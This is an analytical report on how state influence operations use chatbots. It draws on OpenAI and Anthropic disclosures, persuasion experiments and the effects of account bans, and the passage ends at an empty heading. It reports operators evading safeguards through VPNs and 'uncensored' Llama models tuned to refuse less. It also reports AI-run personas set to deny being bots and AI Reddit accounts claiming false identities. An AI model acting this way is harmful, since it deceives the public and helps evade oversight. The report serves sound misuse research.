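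An official denial means that a government thought a rumour worth answering, and most of the operations in the table achieved less than that. But anyone with good Spanish could write the few sentences that a short recording needs, and a convincing voice is probably harder to produce. OpenAI also said that AI-generated fakes were a minority of the group's work.

### Fake research institutes

The Social Research Center presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region. Its leader, "Mia Clark", was invented, but it had real employees, who interviewed experts and produced much of its published material themselves. OpenAI, as quoted by Antoniuk, believes that they did not know they were working for Russians and "conducted research tasks in good faith".

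OpenAI called this the most complex attempt to run a front identity that it had disrupted in two and a half years. The hard part was finding, paying and deceiving the staff, and ChatGPT mostly helped with the paperwork. Russian operators had used a similar method before chatbots were widely available. OpenAI compared the centre to a 2020 operation, linked to the Internet Research Agency, that posed as an independent news outlet.

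Another group of Russian ChatGPT users, whom OpenAI banned in August 2026, promoted the International Burke Institute, a front that had taken less work to fill with articles. The institute describes itself as an expert community based in Israel and publishes a "sovereignty index" that favours Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. One article on migration carried the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food science.

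Journalists could check parts of this without OpenAI's logs. For *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reached Susan Ariel Aaronson, a George Washington University professor whom the site listed as an expert. She said she had no association with the institute. Another listed author had not known the site was using her name, and two listed experts had died before the institute existed. The institute rejected the accusation that it was not a legitimate think tank.

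The operators copied 36 articles onto the site. ChatGPT could have written plausible ones in an afternoon, but copying was even easier and gave the site real scholarship. The operators used the chatbot mainly for posts that linked to the articles, and told it to remove any sign that the writers were Russian.

The text these operations produced without ChatGPT suggests that its help had some value. An article about Germany referred to "the Svetofor coalition", apparently because software had failed to translate a Slavic word for "traffic light". A Telegram channel that posed as American offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT would almost certainly have avoided both mistakes.

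Despite its better English, the operation's social media posts typically got few views. Its Telegram channels did better, with around 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One of the channels linked to the group is the source of "hazzy".

### Articles under false names

Bogus Bylines is the best evidence that a chatbot can help an influence operation reach the public. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Persian to improve long English articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. They also used it to write pitches to editors, then offered the articles to small and medium-sized outlets under seven invented names.

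Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that most of the invented authors had their own social media accounts and supposedly lived in the United States. One name, "Michael Harrison", had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign.

OpenAI found almost 100 articles that roughly a dozen outlets published or republished between July 2025 and October 2026. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes one in a small Florida newspaper, in which "Ervin B. Hoskins" warned Americans about the consequences of the war.

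Linvill judged this case very differently from the Russian one. He told NPR that AI was valuable to the Iranians "above and beyond just being a shortcut" because it gave them text that sounded authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thought an Iranian operation would have struggled much more with this a few years earlier.

His argument is convincing because an editor normally reads an article before accepting it, so publication is a better test of the writing than a view count. But the total of almost 100 overstates how often the articles passed that test. One outlet was Daily Kos, an American political site, where the fake author posted in a community section that anyone can join and that staff do not review before publication. Republished articles may also count more than once.

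The Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors, according to an NBC News count that NPR cites. Good English may have helped the articles get published, but editors may also have liked the arguments. Without knowing how many pitches editors rejected, we can't tell how much ChatGPT helped persuade them.

AI probably improved the quality of the operation's language more than its speed. The operation produced almost 100 articles in 15 months, which is fewer than seven a month, or about one for each false name. Two or three people who wrote good English could have managed that without AI.

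ChatGPT alone does not explain the success of Bogus Bylines, because earlier Iranian operations used it without similar results. In 2024, STORM-2035 used it to write long articles and short comments in English and Spanish, and put the articles on five websites, according to OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024). In another Iranian case, OpenAI found that an X account had only 157 followers in January 2025, while it followed 895 accounts. Later models may have written better, but Bogus Bylines also had a better plan, which was to reach readers through existing publications.

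Linvill's comparison with "a few years ago" also measures the gain from AI in general. ChatGPT itself probably added little, because by 2025 other chatbots and open-weight models could edit an English article too.

The number of people who read the articles is unknown. The articles often drew few comments or reactions, but one of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI put the operation in Category Four, which is meant for content that mainstream media amplify. That rating is generous, because the articles ran in a dozen small and medium-sized outlets, one of which let the author post without review.

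### Bulk comments

Chatbots save labour most obviously in writing comments. An operator can request a hundred short comments at once and get them in seconds. One user in "Tech and Tariffs", the other Chinese group from June 2026, called its accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for commenters who flood a platform. The group often asked for a fixed number of comments in a colloquial tone, with short character limits.

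But there is little sign that these comments attracted real readers:

- **STORM-2035:** tweets that ChatGPT wrote for this Iranian group typically had 150 to 350 views and no likes, shares or comments, as OpenAI (2025) reported.
- **Nine—emdash Line:** this likely Chinese operation attacked the Philippine president and Hong Kong's democracy activists. Often its own accounts were the only ones that replied to its posts or shared them.
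- **Sneer Review:** the operators had ChatGPT write posts and then replies to those posts, which made it look as if people were having a conversation.

Nine—emdash Line once had one account criticise Hong Kong activists while another defended them. Perhaps the operators hoped an argument would attract outsiders. A chatbot makes such staged conversations easier to produce, but a person can also write both sides.

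The Bogus Bylines operation used ChatGPT to work on articles and to write batches of comments in English and Persian. The articles appeared in real publications, while the comments attracted few likes, views or replies. Since the same chatbot helped with both, how each reached the public probably explains much of the difference.

None of these cases shows whether human-written comments from the same accounts would have done better. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but considers it an open question whether the campaigns change public opinion.

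ChatGPT was less useful than a person for writing some comments. When Data Center Bandwagon asked for insults against Li Ying, ChatGPT refused to write inflammatory or personal attacks on him. Human staff or a more permissive model could have written them.

### Images and video

The two Chinese groups also used ChatGPT to make images. Data Center Bandwagon asked for comic strips about auctions on the American power market and had text added to stock images. Tech and Tariffs asked for political cartoons of President Trump, with instructions to leave out China and Xi Jinping. ChatGPT gave the groups pictures that a small team without an artist could not easily have produced, but the pictures did not attract an audience.

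Stop News, a Russian operation aimed mainly at Africa and Britain, attracted larger audiences with video. Its operators gave ChatGPT long Russian texts and asked for short video scripts, French translations, and descriptions that would rank well in searches. They seem to have used another company's software to create an artificial newsreader.

One of the operation's YouTube channels had about 255,000 views across 50 videos. Its main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts seems to have had more than four retweets. OpenAI found no evidence that people had shared the videos elsewhere or that news media had cited them.

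ChatGPT seems to have written scripts and translated text. Its French was better than that of the captions, which could be the work of a person or a machine. One caption confused *ces* ("these") with *ses* ("his" or "its"), a mistake absent from ChatGPT's translation. As with the Burke Institute, the chatbot improved the language where the operators used it.

OpenAI can also revise its ratings, as it did with Stop News. In 2024 it put the operation in Category Three, largely because British websites appeared to have formed partnerships with it. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites, so OpenAI lowered the rating to Category Two. Dark Clark's rating could fall too if the Peruvian event turns out to have had another cause.

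### Code and monitoring tools

Data Center Bandwagon asked ChatGPT for code to log in to accounts automatically and manage their activity on several platforms. It also used the chatbot for clerical jobs, such as extracting usernames, removing links and formatting data for spreadsheets. An ordinary programmer could write software for all of this, but a propaganda team without one would save time and money by using ChatGPT.

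Requests about surveillance were more ambitious, though ChatGPT's known contribution to them was small:

- Tech and Tariffs wanted a concept for a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons". ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, with nothing on how to collect it.
- In 2025 a user with likely links to a Chinese government entity asked for help with a proposal to compare transport bookings with police records, so that the authorities would have early warning of travel by Uyghurs they considered high-risk.
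- Another user asked for promotional material and project plans for a social media "probe", supposedly for a government client.

A well-written proposal may help such a project get money, which could seriously affect the people it targets. But in the two 2025 cases, ChatGPT neither built the tools nor did any monitoring, and nobody has confirmed that a Chinese agency used either tool.

State operations gained even less from using chatbots for online research. One user asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which didn't answer either question. OpenAI wrote that AI gave the operators of Nine—emdash Line, who did similar research, "greater convenience, but not necessarily a greater capability".

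Anthropic's findings suggest larger gains in software development. In June 2026, the company banned an account that used Claude to build a commercial surveillance platform for spying on people in Iran and the Persian Gulf. According to Axios, AI increasingly lets a single government employee or contractor automate work that used to need a team. If so, this is a real gain, because most officials can't program and hiring a team takes time. But Anthropic caught the platform before it was operating, so we don't know how well it would have worked.

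Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but not fundamentally changing who governments target. Lower costs can still harm people, because a government that once had the staff to watch only its best-known critics could start watching lesser-known ones too.

### Running accounts automatically

In the cases so far, people decided what to post and when. But the operators of a fake-persona service that Anthropic found in 2025 used Claude to help write comments and to decide when the fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts.

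The system kept a record of each persona's characteristics, past activity and political themes, so that the account would behave consistently. Operators also set the accounts to answer with humour or sarcasm if accused of being bots, according to Candid.Technology. At least four campaigns used the network. The activity resembled that of a state operation, but Anthropic found no link to a government.

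Here the chatbot made some of the decisions that the people who run fake accounts would otherwise make. This could help much more than faster writing, because keeping hundreds of personas consistent for months takes a lot of staff time. The Chinese network claimed to have 300 operators in one province, and a system like this might let far fewer people run the same number of accounts. Such a system would not protect the accounts from removal or find them an audience.

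AI agents, which carry out a series of steps with little supervision, could take this further. The clearest move toward this by late 2026 was in hacking. The chapter on cyber operations in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes how Claude's role shifted from assistant to orchestrator. Anthropic judges how much AI adds to an attack by comparing the attack's speed, scale and depth with and without AI.

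The same publication covers nine influence operations from places including Russia, Iran, Turkey and the Persian Gulf. Some groups created hundreds of accounts that looked like ordinary people's and used them to push the same political view for a week, according to WDBO, a Florida radio station. These operations were larger than most of OpenAI's cases, but the number of accounts is weak evidence of whether anyone listened to them.

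State propagandists also used Claude for more familiar work. DiResta writes that Iranian propagandists had it help with the guiding principles of their work and with preparations for the funeral of the country's Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, part of Russia's state media, used it to produce articles. A government could have had people do any of this, so these examples don't yet show that state operations have gained much from chatbots. A state operation whose agents won the trust of real users over several months would be stronger evidence.

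### What companies catch and publish

Nearly all of these cases come from companies that looked for misuse of their own products, which limits what we can conclude from the comparison. OpenAI, for example, described its 2025 findings about Chinese government users as a "limited snapshot" of how they use AI.

Companies are also more likely to catch someone who pastes in a report naming targets and colleagues than someone who asks for a translation, because the report gives investigators much more information. Suppose 20 operations use ChatGPT for internal reports and another 20 use it only for translation. If OpenAI catches half of the first group and a tenth of the second, it will find ten report writers and two translators. Report writing would then look five times as common as translation, although the two are equally common.

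The companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". Published cases may make chatbots look more useful to propagandists than they usually are, because companies have little reason to report minor uses such as translating a few posts.

Other biases work in the opposite direction. A social media company usually finds an operation once its posts are circulating, but Anthropic says "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built", according to WDBO. If Anthropic bans the users at that stage, the operation may have little reach because it never properly started. The most careful operators are also the least likely to appear in any company's report, and they may be the ones who gain most from AI.

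The comparison therefore doesn't reliably show how often operators use chatbots for each task. It is more reliable about what happened in particular cases, especially where outsiders can check the results. For example, anyone can read the articles by "Ervin B. Hoskins" that are still online, and reporters could ask the Burke Institute's supposed experts whether they had ever worked with the institute.

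Evidence about older models may also become outdated quickly. The operators in the influence and surveillance cases that Anthropic published in September 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos.

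## What do experiments show about AI-written propaganda?

AI-written articles can persuade people about as well as propaganda written by humans, and a chatbot arguing by text can persuade them better than expert debaters can. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to read or talk, so we can learn much less from the results about fake accounts that have to find their own audience, and very little about threats.

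### More articles from the same website

The best evidence on output comes from a real Russian influence operation, whose site DC Weekly posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after 20 September 2023, when the site began to use OpenAI's GPT-3. Darren Linvill, a co-author, later judged the Russian and Iranian ChatGPT cases for NPR.

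Until that date, the site had copied articles almost word for word from outlets such as The Gateway Pundit and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. Afterwards it rewrote stories, many of them from Fox News. One article from the first day included a notice that GPT-3 had generated it.

The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Daily output after the switch was 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier period before it. They didn't compare it with the two months just before the switch because the site had slowed down then, which would have made the increase look larger. The paper's measure of topic diversity also rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about 55%, though the paper calls it "almost twice".

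It is harder to say how much of this was due to AI. Copying an article takes less work than rewriting it, so the operators could probably have published more without GPT-3. The model may have helped more with choosing and slanting stories. According to notes left in the articles by mistake, it scored source material for importance and followed instructions to favour Republicans. The site could therefore use mainstream articles that didn't already have the right slant. The researchers also couldn't rule out that other changes inside the operation raised output.

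The extra volume didn't seem to make the articles less persuasive. Wack and colleagues took ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and surveyed 880 American adults. Reading an article from either period made people more likely to agree with its main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and neither was the difference in how credible people found the site. Twenty articles about one war are a small sample. The older ones also came from established partisan outlets, so the study compared GPT-3's articles with those of experienced writers.

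The AI-written articles probably served mainly to make DC Weekly look like a working news outlet. The site was most successful with a set of carefully invented stories, including one that President Zelensky of Ukraine had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media.

Posting more would probably have helped the Chinese network little. Fewer than 150 of one unit's 50,000 posts on Western platforms had drawn much response. With 2.4 times the output and the same success rate, the unit would have had fewer than 360 such posts out of 120,000. The success rate would probably have fallen, because the extra posts would have competed for the same few readers.

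### Articles and single messages

In December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT came out, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues ran an early test comparing propaganda written by GPT-3 with real propaganda (*How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 2024). They took six articles from covert campaigns that were probably Iranian or Russian. For each article, they gave GPT-3 a sentence or two containing its main point and three unrelated propaganda articles as examples of style, then had it write three new articles on the same topic.

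The researchers then asked 8,221 American adults whether they agreed with several claims, including one that Saudi Arabia had promised to help fund the US–Mexico border wall.

| What participants had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| GPT-3's articles, unedited | 43.5% |
| GPT-3's articles, without two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3's articles, from a prompt in better English | 46.4% |
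| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The best GPT-3 article on each topic, from the better prompt | 52.7% |

The last figure overstates how persuasive GPT-3's articles would be in practice. The researchers identified the best articles from the survey results, which a propagandist wouldn't have when deciding what to publish. Some of those articles probably also ranked highest by luck. The other figures suggest that GPT-3's articles were nearly as persuasive as the originals and that a fluent English speaker could make up most of the difference with little work.

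These effects are large, perhaps because few participants had firm opinions on such obscure claims. Japanese voters' opinions of their own prime minister would be harder to change.

The original propaganda was also easy to match, since only 52.4% of participants thought it was well written. GPT-3 did at least as well on this measure. This supports the view, suggested by real operations, that AI helps most when operators write badly in their audience's language.

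A larger model doesn't seem to help much with this kind of text. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, tested 720 messages on ten American political issues, written by 24 models of very different sizes. The gains in persuasiveness shrank as the models grew. A single message is the format closest to a social media post, so an operator who only needs posts has little reason to prefer the largest model.

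### Conversations

Chatbots are more persuasive when they can respond to objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people roughly 10 points, 41% more than the roughly 7 points from a 200-word message it had written.

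The study separated several possible reasons for the models' success, including post-training, which is the further training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o with different post-training | 3.5 |
| A second model that picks the most persuasive reply (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
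| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the participant | 0.4 |

Personalisation therefore did little, even when the model knew a participant's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, so the psychological profiles that companies such as GoLaxy promise look less useful for propaganda. Profiles may still be very useful for intimidation, where the police need to know who a dissident's parents are and where they live.

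Factual density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation, explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between the study's conditions. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The claims didn't have to be true, and when the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. But telling an open-weight model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

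*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) later tested seven frontier models on 19,145 Americans and found that the same instruction to use information made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0 percentage points. The study covered only two issues, the minimum wage and university fees for illegal immigrants, whereas the 2025 experiments covered hundreds. Factual density probably matters in general, but an operator can't assume that asking for more facts will make every model more persuasive.

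Chen and colleagues also found that the chatbots were more persuasive than real campaign advertising. On university fees, the chatbots raised support by 20.3 points on average, compared with 13.5 for a video. But the video lasted at most a minute and viewers couldn't interact with it, so the comparison partly measures the advantage of conversation over a short video.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest test of AI against human persuaders. Its four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. Ordinary people moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points after about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI models moved opinions 4.6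 points more than the debaters did.

The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. The AI normally answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters', it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and only tied with the coached debaters.

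An operator who wanted a fake account to pass as a person would have to accept most of these limits, because people can't write 300 words in a second. The account would then lose the AI's advantage over experts. If someone were willing to talk to it for that long, it could still argue as well as a champion debater, and probably better than most of the network's 300 operators.

In the last of the four experiments, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. So the AI could also change what people did, at least when the stakes were low.

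Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months after the conversations about politics, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also found no lasting effect on donations. An operation that wanted to change opinions permanently might have to talk to the same people repeatedly, but none of these experiments tested whether that works.

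### Open-weight and frontier models

In the 2025 conversation experiments, a small open-weight model came close to frontier models in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues started with Llama-3.1-8B, which is small enough to run on a laptop and moved people's views by about 6 points. They then had it write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade. This raised the effect to about 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version performed best, at 11.8 points.

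But the second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained through OpenAI's service on 56,283 conversations. A police unit that copied the method exactly would have needed an American company's help and very many test subjects. An open-weight model could probably have done the same job, but the study didn't test one.

A smaller experiment included a newer Chinese model. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well five models, including DeepSeek v3.2, GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, could influence what shoppers chose. It found no significant difference between any two models, but with only about 80 people per model in each condition, it could have missed a fairly large one. In one condition, the models' success rates ranged from 28.7% to 50.6%.

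The large political experiments of 2026 used only closed models, so they don't show whether the gap has grown. None of these studies tested DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen2.5, the language models in the Chinese status reports, although the 2025 conversation experiments included the older Qwen1.5. The participants in all the political experiments were also British or American, and a model that argues well in English may be weaker in Japanese.

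For posts and articles, a frontier chatbot therefore probably has almost no advantage over a good open-weight model. The advantage may be a few points in long conversations, but there is no sign that the police-linked user's teams tried to hold such conversations.

### Finding a reader

Participants in these studies had agreed to pay attention, which is the hardest thing for a propagandist to get people to do. On social media, most people never see a given post, and those who do can scroll past it. Tappin (2025) argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* that researchers have focused too much on the effect per person and too little on how many people a message reaches.

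The Takaichi videos illustrate his point. None had more than four views when OpenAI checked. GPT-3's unedited articles made an extra 19 of every 100 readers agree with a claim. A video as persuasive as those articles would win over less than one extra person among four viewers. Doubling its persuasiveness would raise that to about one and a half, while showing the original video to 400 people would raise it to 76. Reach can vary by far more than a hundredfold, as the six Rybar tweets showed.

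A covert experiment on Reddit came closer to real conditions. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions for others to challenge. For each post, language models produced 16 possible replies, and an automated contest chose which one to publish. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments from 33 of these accounts. In 43% of the comments, the AI claimed an identity or personal experience it didn't have, such as a profession.

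Individual accounts reportedly earned between 6 and 12 "deltas", which users award when a comment changes their mind. The AI therefore persuaded some people who hadn't signed up for an experiment. But nobody assigned human and AI replies at random, so we can't tell whether human commenters would have earned more deltas or fewer. The forum's readers had also asked for opposing arguments, and a fake account on X can't assume that its readers want them.

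The Zurich researchers' Reddit accounts seem to have lasted longer than many of those in the Takaichi campaign. They posted about 46 comments each on average, and the researchers told the moderators about them only after four months, when the experiment was over. AI may therefore help an operation with a few careful accounts more than one with thousands of disposable ones. Operations can also reach an existing audience, as the Iranian operators did by getting their articles into real publications.

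### Frightening people

Persuasion experiments are relevant to the network's smear campaigns because operators wanted their stories about Wang Dan to change what other people thought of him. In the 2026 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues found that participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones. Participants were about as likely to feel that their partner had lied whether few or many of the partner's claims were false. Invented details might therefore work about as well as real ones in a smear, if somebody reads it.

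Unlike propaganda, a threat can work without changing the target's opinions. Hui Bo, for example, cancelled his protest after his mother begged him to stay away, not because of a well-argued message.

None of the experiments measured fear or whether people stopped speaking in public. Researchers can't ethically threaten randomly chosen dissidents, but they could measure how often targeted dissidents posted before and after a wave of harassment, and compare them with similar dissidents whom the network had left alone. To do this properly, they would need platform records of private threats and deleted posts.

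The findings about output may be more relevant to harassment than those about persuasion. Wack and colleagues point out that propaganda doesn't have to be credible if the goal is to flood a conversation. Operators could use AI to bury a dissident's posts under abuse or write thousands of false complaints.

AI can also disguise repetition. Operators have long used CopyPasta, pasting the same message from many accounts. Repetition makes claims seem more believable, and *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines how AI could strengthen the tactic by rewording the message each time. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that varied wording could also make propaganda harder to detect, though they didn't test this. If they are right, a platform might take a thousand differently worded complaints about Hui more seriously than a thousand identical ones. But open-weight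 models can reword complaints too, so ChatGPT wouldn't offer much of an advantage.

### Groups of AI-run accounts

Some researchers expect AI "swarms", groups of accounts that keep stable identities, coordinate, and adapt to people's responses. A swarm could make a dissident feel surrounded by hostile strangers. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) leaves their effects to future research. It recommends measuring how far a campaign has these features, because people may still make the main decisions while AI writes the messages.

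*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI-run campaigns with up to 100,000 agents, but the audience is simulated too. When an artificial "civilian" sees a post, another model assesses it, and a fixed rule determines whether the civilian's beliefs change. The researchers compare the result with a run that has no propagandists. This can show how a campaign's design affects who sees what, but not how real people would react, because the researchers choose the rule for changing beliefs. They state that their results don't estimate persuasion in the real world.

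In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan, Siegel and Velez (2026) forecast that AI will affect politics most by helping actors with limited resources produce content and monitor people, while lasting changes in public opinion remain difficult. This fits the experiments fairly well. A small police force that could never afford hundreds of operators might therefore gain more from such tools than the Chinese network.

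## What can banning accounts achieve?

Banning an account takes one tool away from an operator, who can usually find another. In the Chinese case, the network lost a tool for editing its status reports. The investigation behind the ban probably hurt the network more, because it gave outsiders a hashtag to search for and revealed many of its tactics and roughly how many people worked on the operations.

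### From detection to publication

The process starts when something draws OpenAI's attention to an account, such as a tip from another company or an unusual pattern of use. At this stage the operator loses nothing and doesn't know that anyone is looking.

Investigators then try to find out who the user is and what else they run. A single detail can tie an account to a known group. In a Chinese hacking case that OpenAI published in October 2025, the email address behind one ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or opening harmful files.

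The ban ends the user's access and makes it obvious that OpenAI has noticed them. They can try to open another account with a new email address.

OpenAI may also share what it has learned with partners "where appropriate", as quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. Sharing can disrupt an operator's work more than the ban does, because a company such as Meta can then remove the fake accounts that reach the public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI also gave the authorities information on its two cases from October 2026. Its case study of the police-linked user doesn't mention giving the authorities information, though OpenAI may have done so without disclosing it.

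The last step is publication, which lets researchers, journalists and targets use the findings, though operators can read them too. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks, or about two a month. That number measures how busy its investigators were, but not how much harm they prevented.

### Was the exposure worth more than the lost access?

In the Chinese case, exposing the operation almost certainly achieved more than banning the account, mainly because the user lost so little by being banned. The user could have given the next monthly report to Qwen or a colleague. The exposure gave outsiders details of an operation that its managers had wanted to keep secret.

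The 2023 US charges had already described fake personas, death threats and disrupted video meetings. The ChatGPT logs added a current campaign against a foreign leader, a claimed headcount for one province, and how operators tried to use platforms' complaint systems against dissidents.

The information about complaints is probably the most useful to the platforms. X could check whether the reports against Hui Bo came from connected accounts, and Hui could cite OpenAI's findings in an appeal. Bluesky could look for groups of accounts created on the same day under the same name. But OpenAI doesn't report that any platform did these things, and the platforms had apparently removed many of the Takaichi accounts without its help.

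Some of the information also went out of date quickly. The operators replaced their hashtag after about three weeks, just to improve the Japanese, and could quickly replace it again. Knowledge of how the teams work should last longer, because a police force can't reorganise hundreds of staff so easily.

Exposure didn't stop the wider operation. In June and July 2026, several months after OpenAI's disclosure, Spamouflage was altering flyers for a Safeguard Defenders event.

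The exposure may have had consequences for the user. OpenAI did not publish the person's name, but superiors who recognised the user's reports would have learned that someone had given the names of targets to an American company. Fear of the same trouble might do more than the loss of one account to discourage colleagues from using ChatGPT.

The Russian case from October 2026 is a clearer example of what exposure can add. The operators' chats provided new information about campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to NPR. Exposure could also make the Social Research Center harder to run, because some of its Latin American employees might leave if they found out whom they were working for. Replacing them would mean finding and deceiving new researchers, which would be much harder than opening new ChatGPT accounts.

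### What the ban left in place

The network kept its staff, its accounts on other platforms and its local AI models. Police could still question dissidents' parents. None of this depended on ChatGPT, so OpenAI had no direct way to affect it.

OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) stated that the operations OpenAI had banned by then had gained no significant audience from its services. If that is right, they probably didn't lose much of an audience when they were banned. According to LAist, Nimmo told reporters that year that AI could increase output and improve translations, but that operators without a believable way to distribute their content were "going to struggle".

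Banning ChatGPT accounts may change little on social media. After OpenAI closed the accounts of Nine—emdash Line, the likely Chinese operation that attacked the Philippine president, part of the operation's network on X was still running. Philstar.com, a Philippine news site, found those X accounts independently.

A ban on one user also does not stop others with similar jobs. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that users in China had reached ChatGPT through VPNs and asked it for insults against Li Ying, known as "Teacher Li". They also tried to harass at least three other Chinese political commentators. OpenAI could not say why the users had chosen an American model. They may never have heard of the user it had banned earlier, or may have thought they could avoid the same mistake.

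OpenAI's country blocks have similar limits. The company does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators it banned in October 2026 had used VPNs, as had the Iranian ones, according to Antoniuk. The blocks may deter ordinary users, but someone who runs fake accounts for a living probably needs a VPN anyway.

### Do banned operators come back?

Some banned users return. In October 2025, OpenAI described the Russians behind Stop News as "recidivist", or repeat offenders. It had first exposed them a year earlier, but they used ChatGPT again to write for websites that posed as the same news outlets as before.

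The operators asked for far fewer images than before and seemed to use other companies' tools to make videos. The French agency VIGINUM noticed that the operation's use of AI images fell sharply after Meta and OpenAI wrote about it. The operators may have wanted to be harder to recognise, or they may just have come to prefer video.

OpenAI gave the same label to STORM-2035, the Iranian group, in June 2025. Two repeat offenders among more than 40 networks would be under 5%, but the true share is almost certainly higher because OpenAI can count only the operators it recognises when they return to ChatGPT. Someone who comes back with a new email address and topic may look like a new case.

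Operators can also turn to a competitor's models. In 2024 OpenAI disrupted an operation it called "A2Z". The next year Anthropic exposed the fake-persona service that used Claude to decide when accounts should like or share posts, and OpenAI used the details Anthropic published to link the service to the actor behind A2Z. OpenAI doesn't say whether the actor turned to Claude because of the ban or had been using both companies' models all along.

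#### CopyCop's own models

CopyCop, a Russian network of fake news websites, went further and set up its own models. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) concludes that John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs the sites with support from Russian military intelligence. The network's history includes DC Weekly, the site that started rewriting articles with GPT-3 in 2023. An earlier Recorded Future study of CopyCop (2024) noted that researchers at Clemson University had connected DC Weekly with a set of newly registered websites.

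By 2025 CopyCop was probably generating its articles with "uncensored" versions of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3, modified to refuse fewer requests. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

There is good evidence that the network runs models itself. During an interview Dougan gave to French television, the screen showed code for Ollama, a program that runs models locally. A website tied to him also had a login page for similar software. Recorded Future is less certain about which model the network uses. It suggests two candidates partly because they were the most popular uncensored versions, which is weak evidence that Dougan chose either.

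There is no evidence that a ban caused Dougan's move to local models. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, he complained that Western models were biased and that there were "no very good models" for amplifying Russian news. He wanted to train models on articles from TASS, the Russian state news agency. His complaint suggests that he left because of the models' answers, so a company may push an operator towards local models without closing an account.

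CopyCop kept growing with its own models. It set up at least 300 websites in the months of 2025 up to September, and its stories regularly reached Category Three or Four on the Breakout Scale. The AI-written articles probably weren't the main reason for that reach, since Recorded Future describes them as filler that makes the sites look believable, while pro-Russian influencers spread the invented stories and fake videos.

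#### The American bot network

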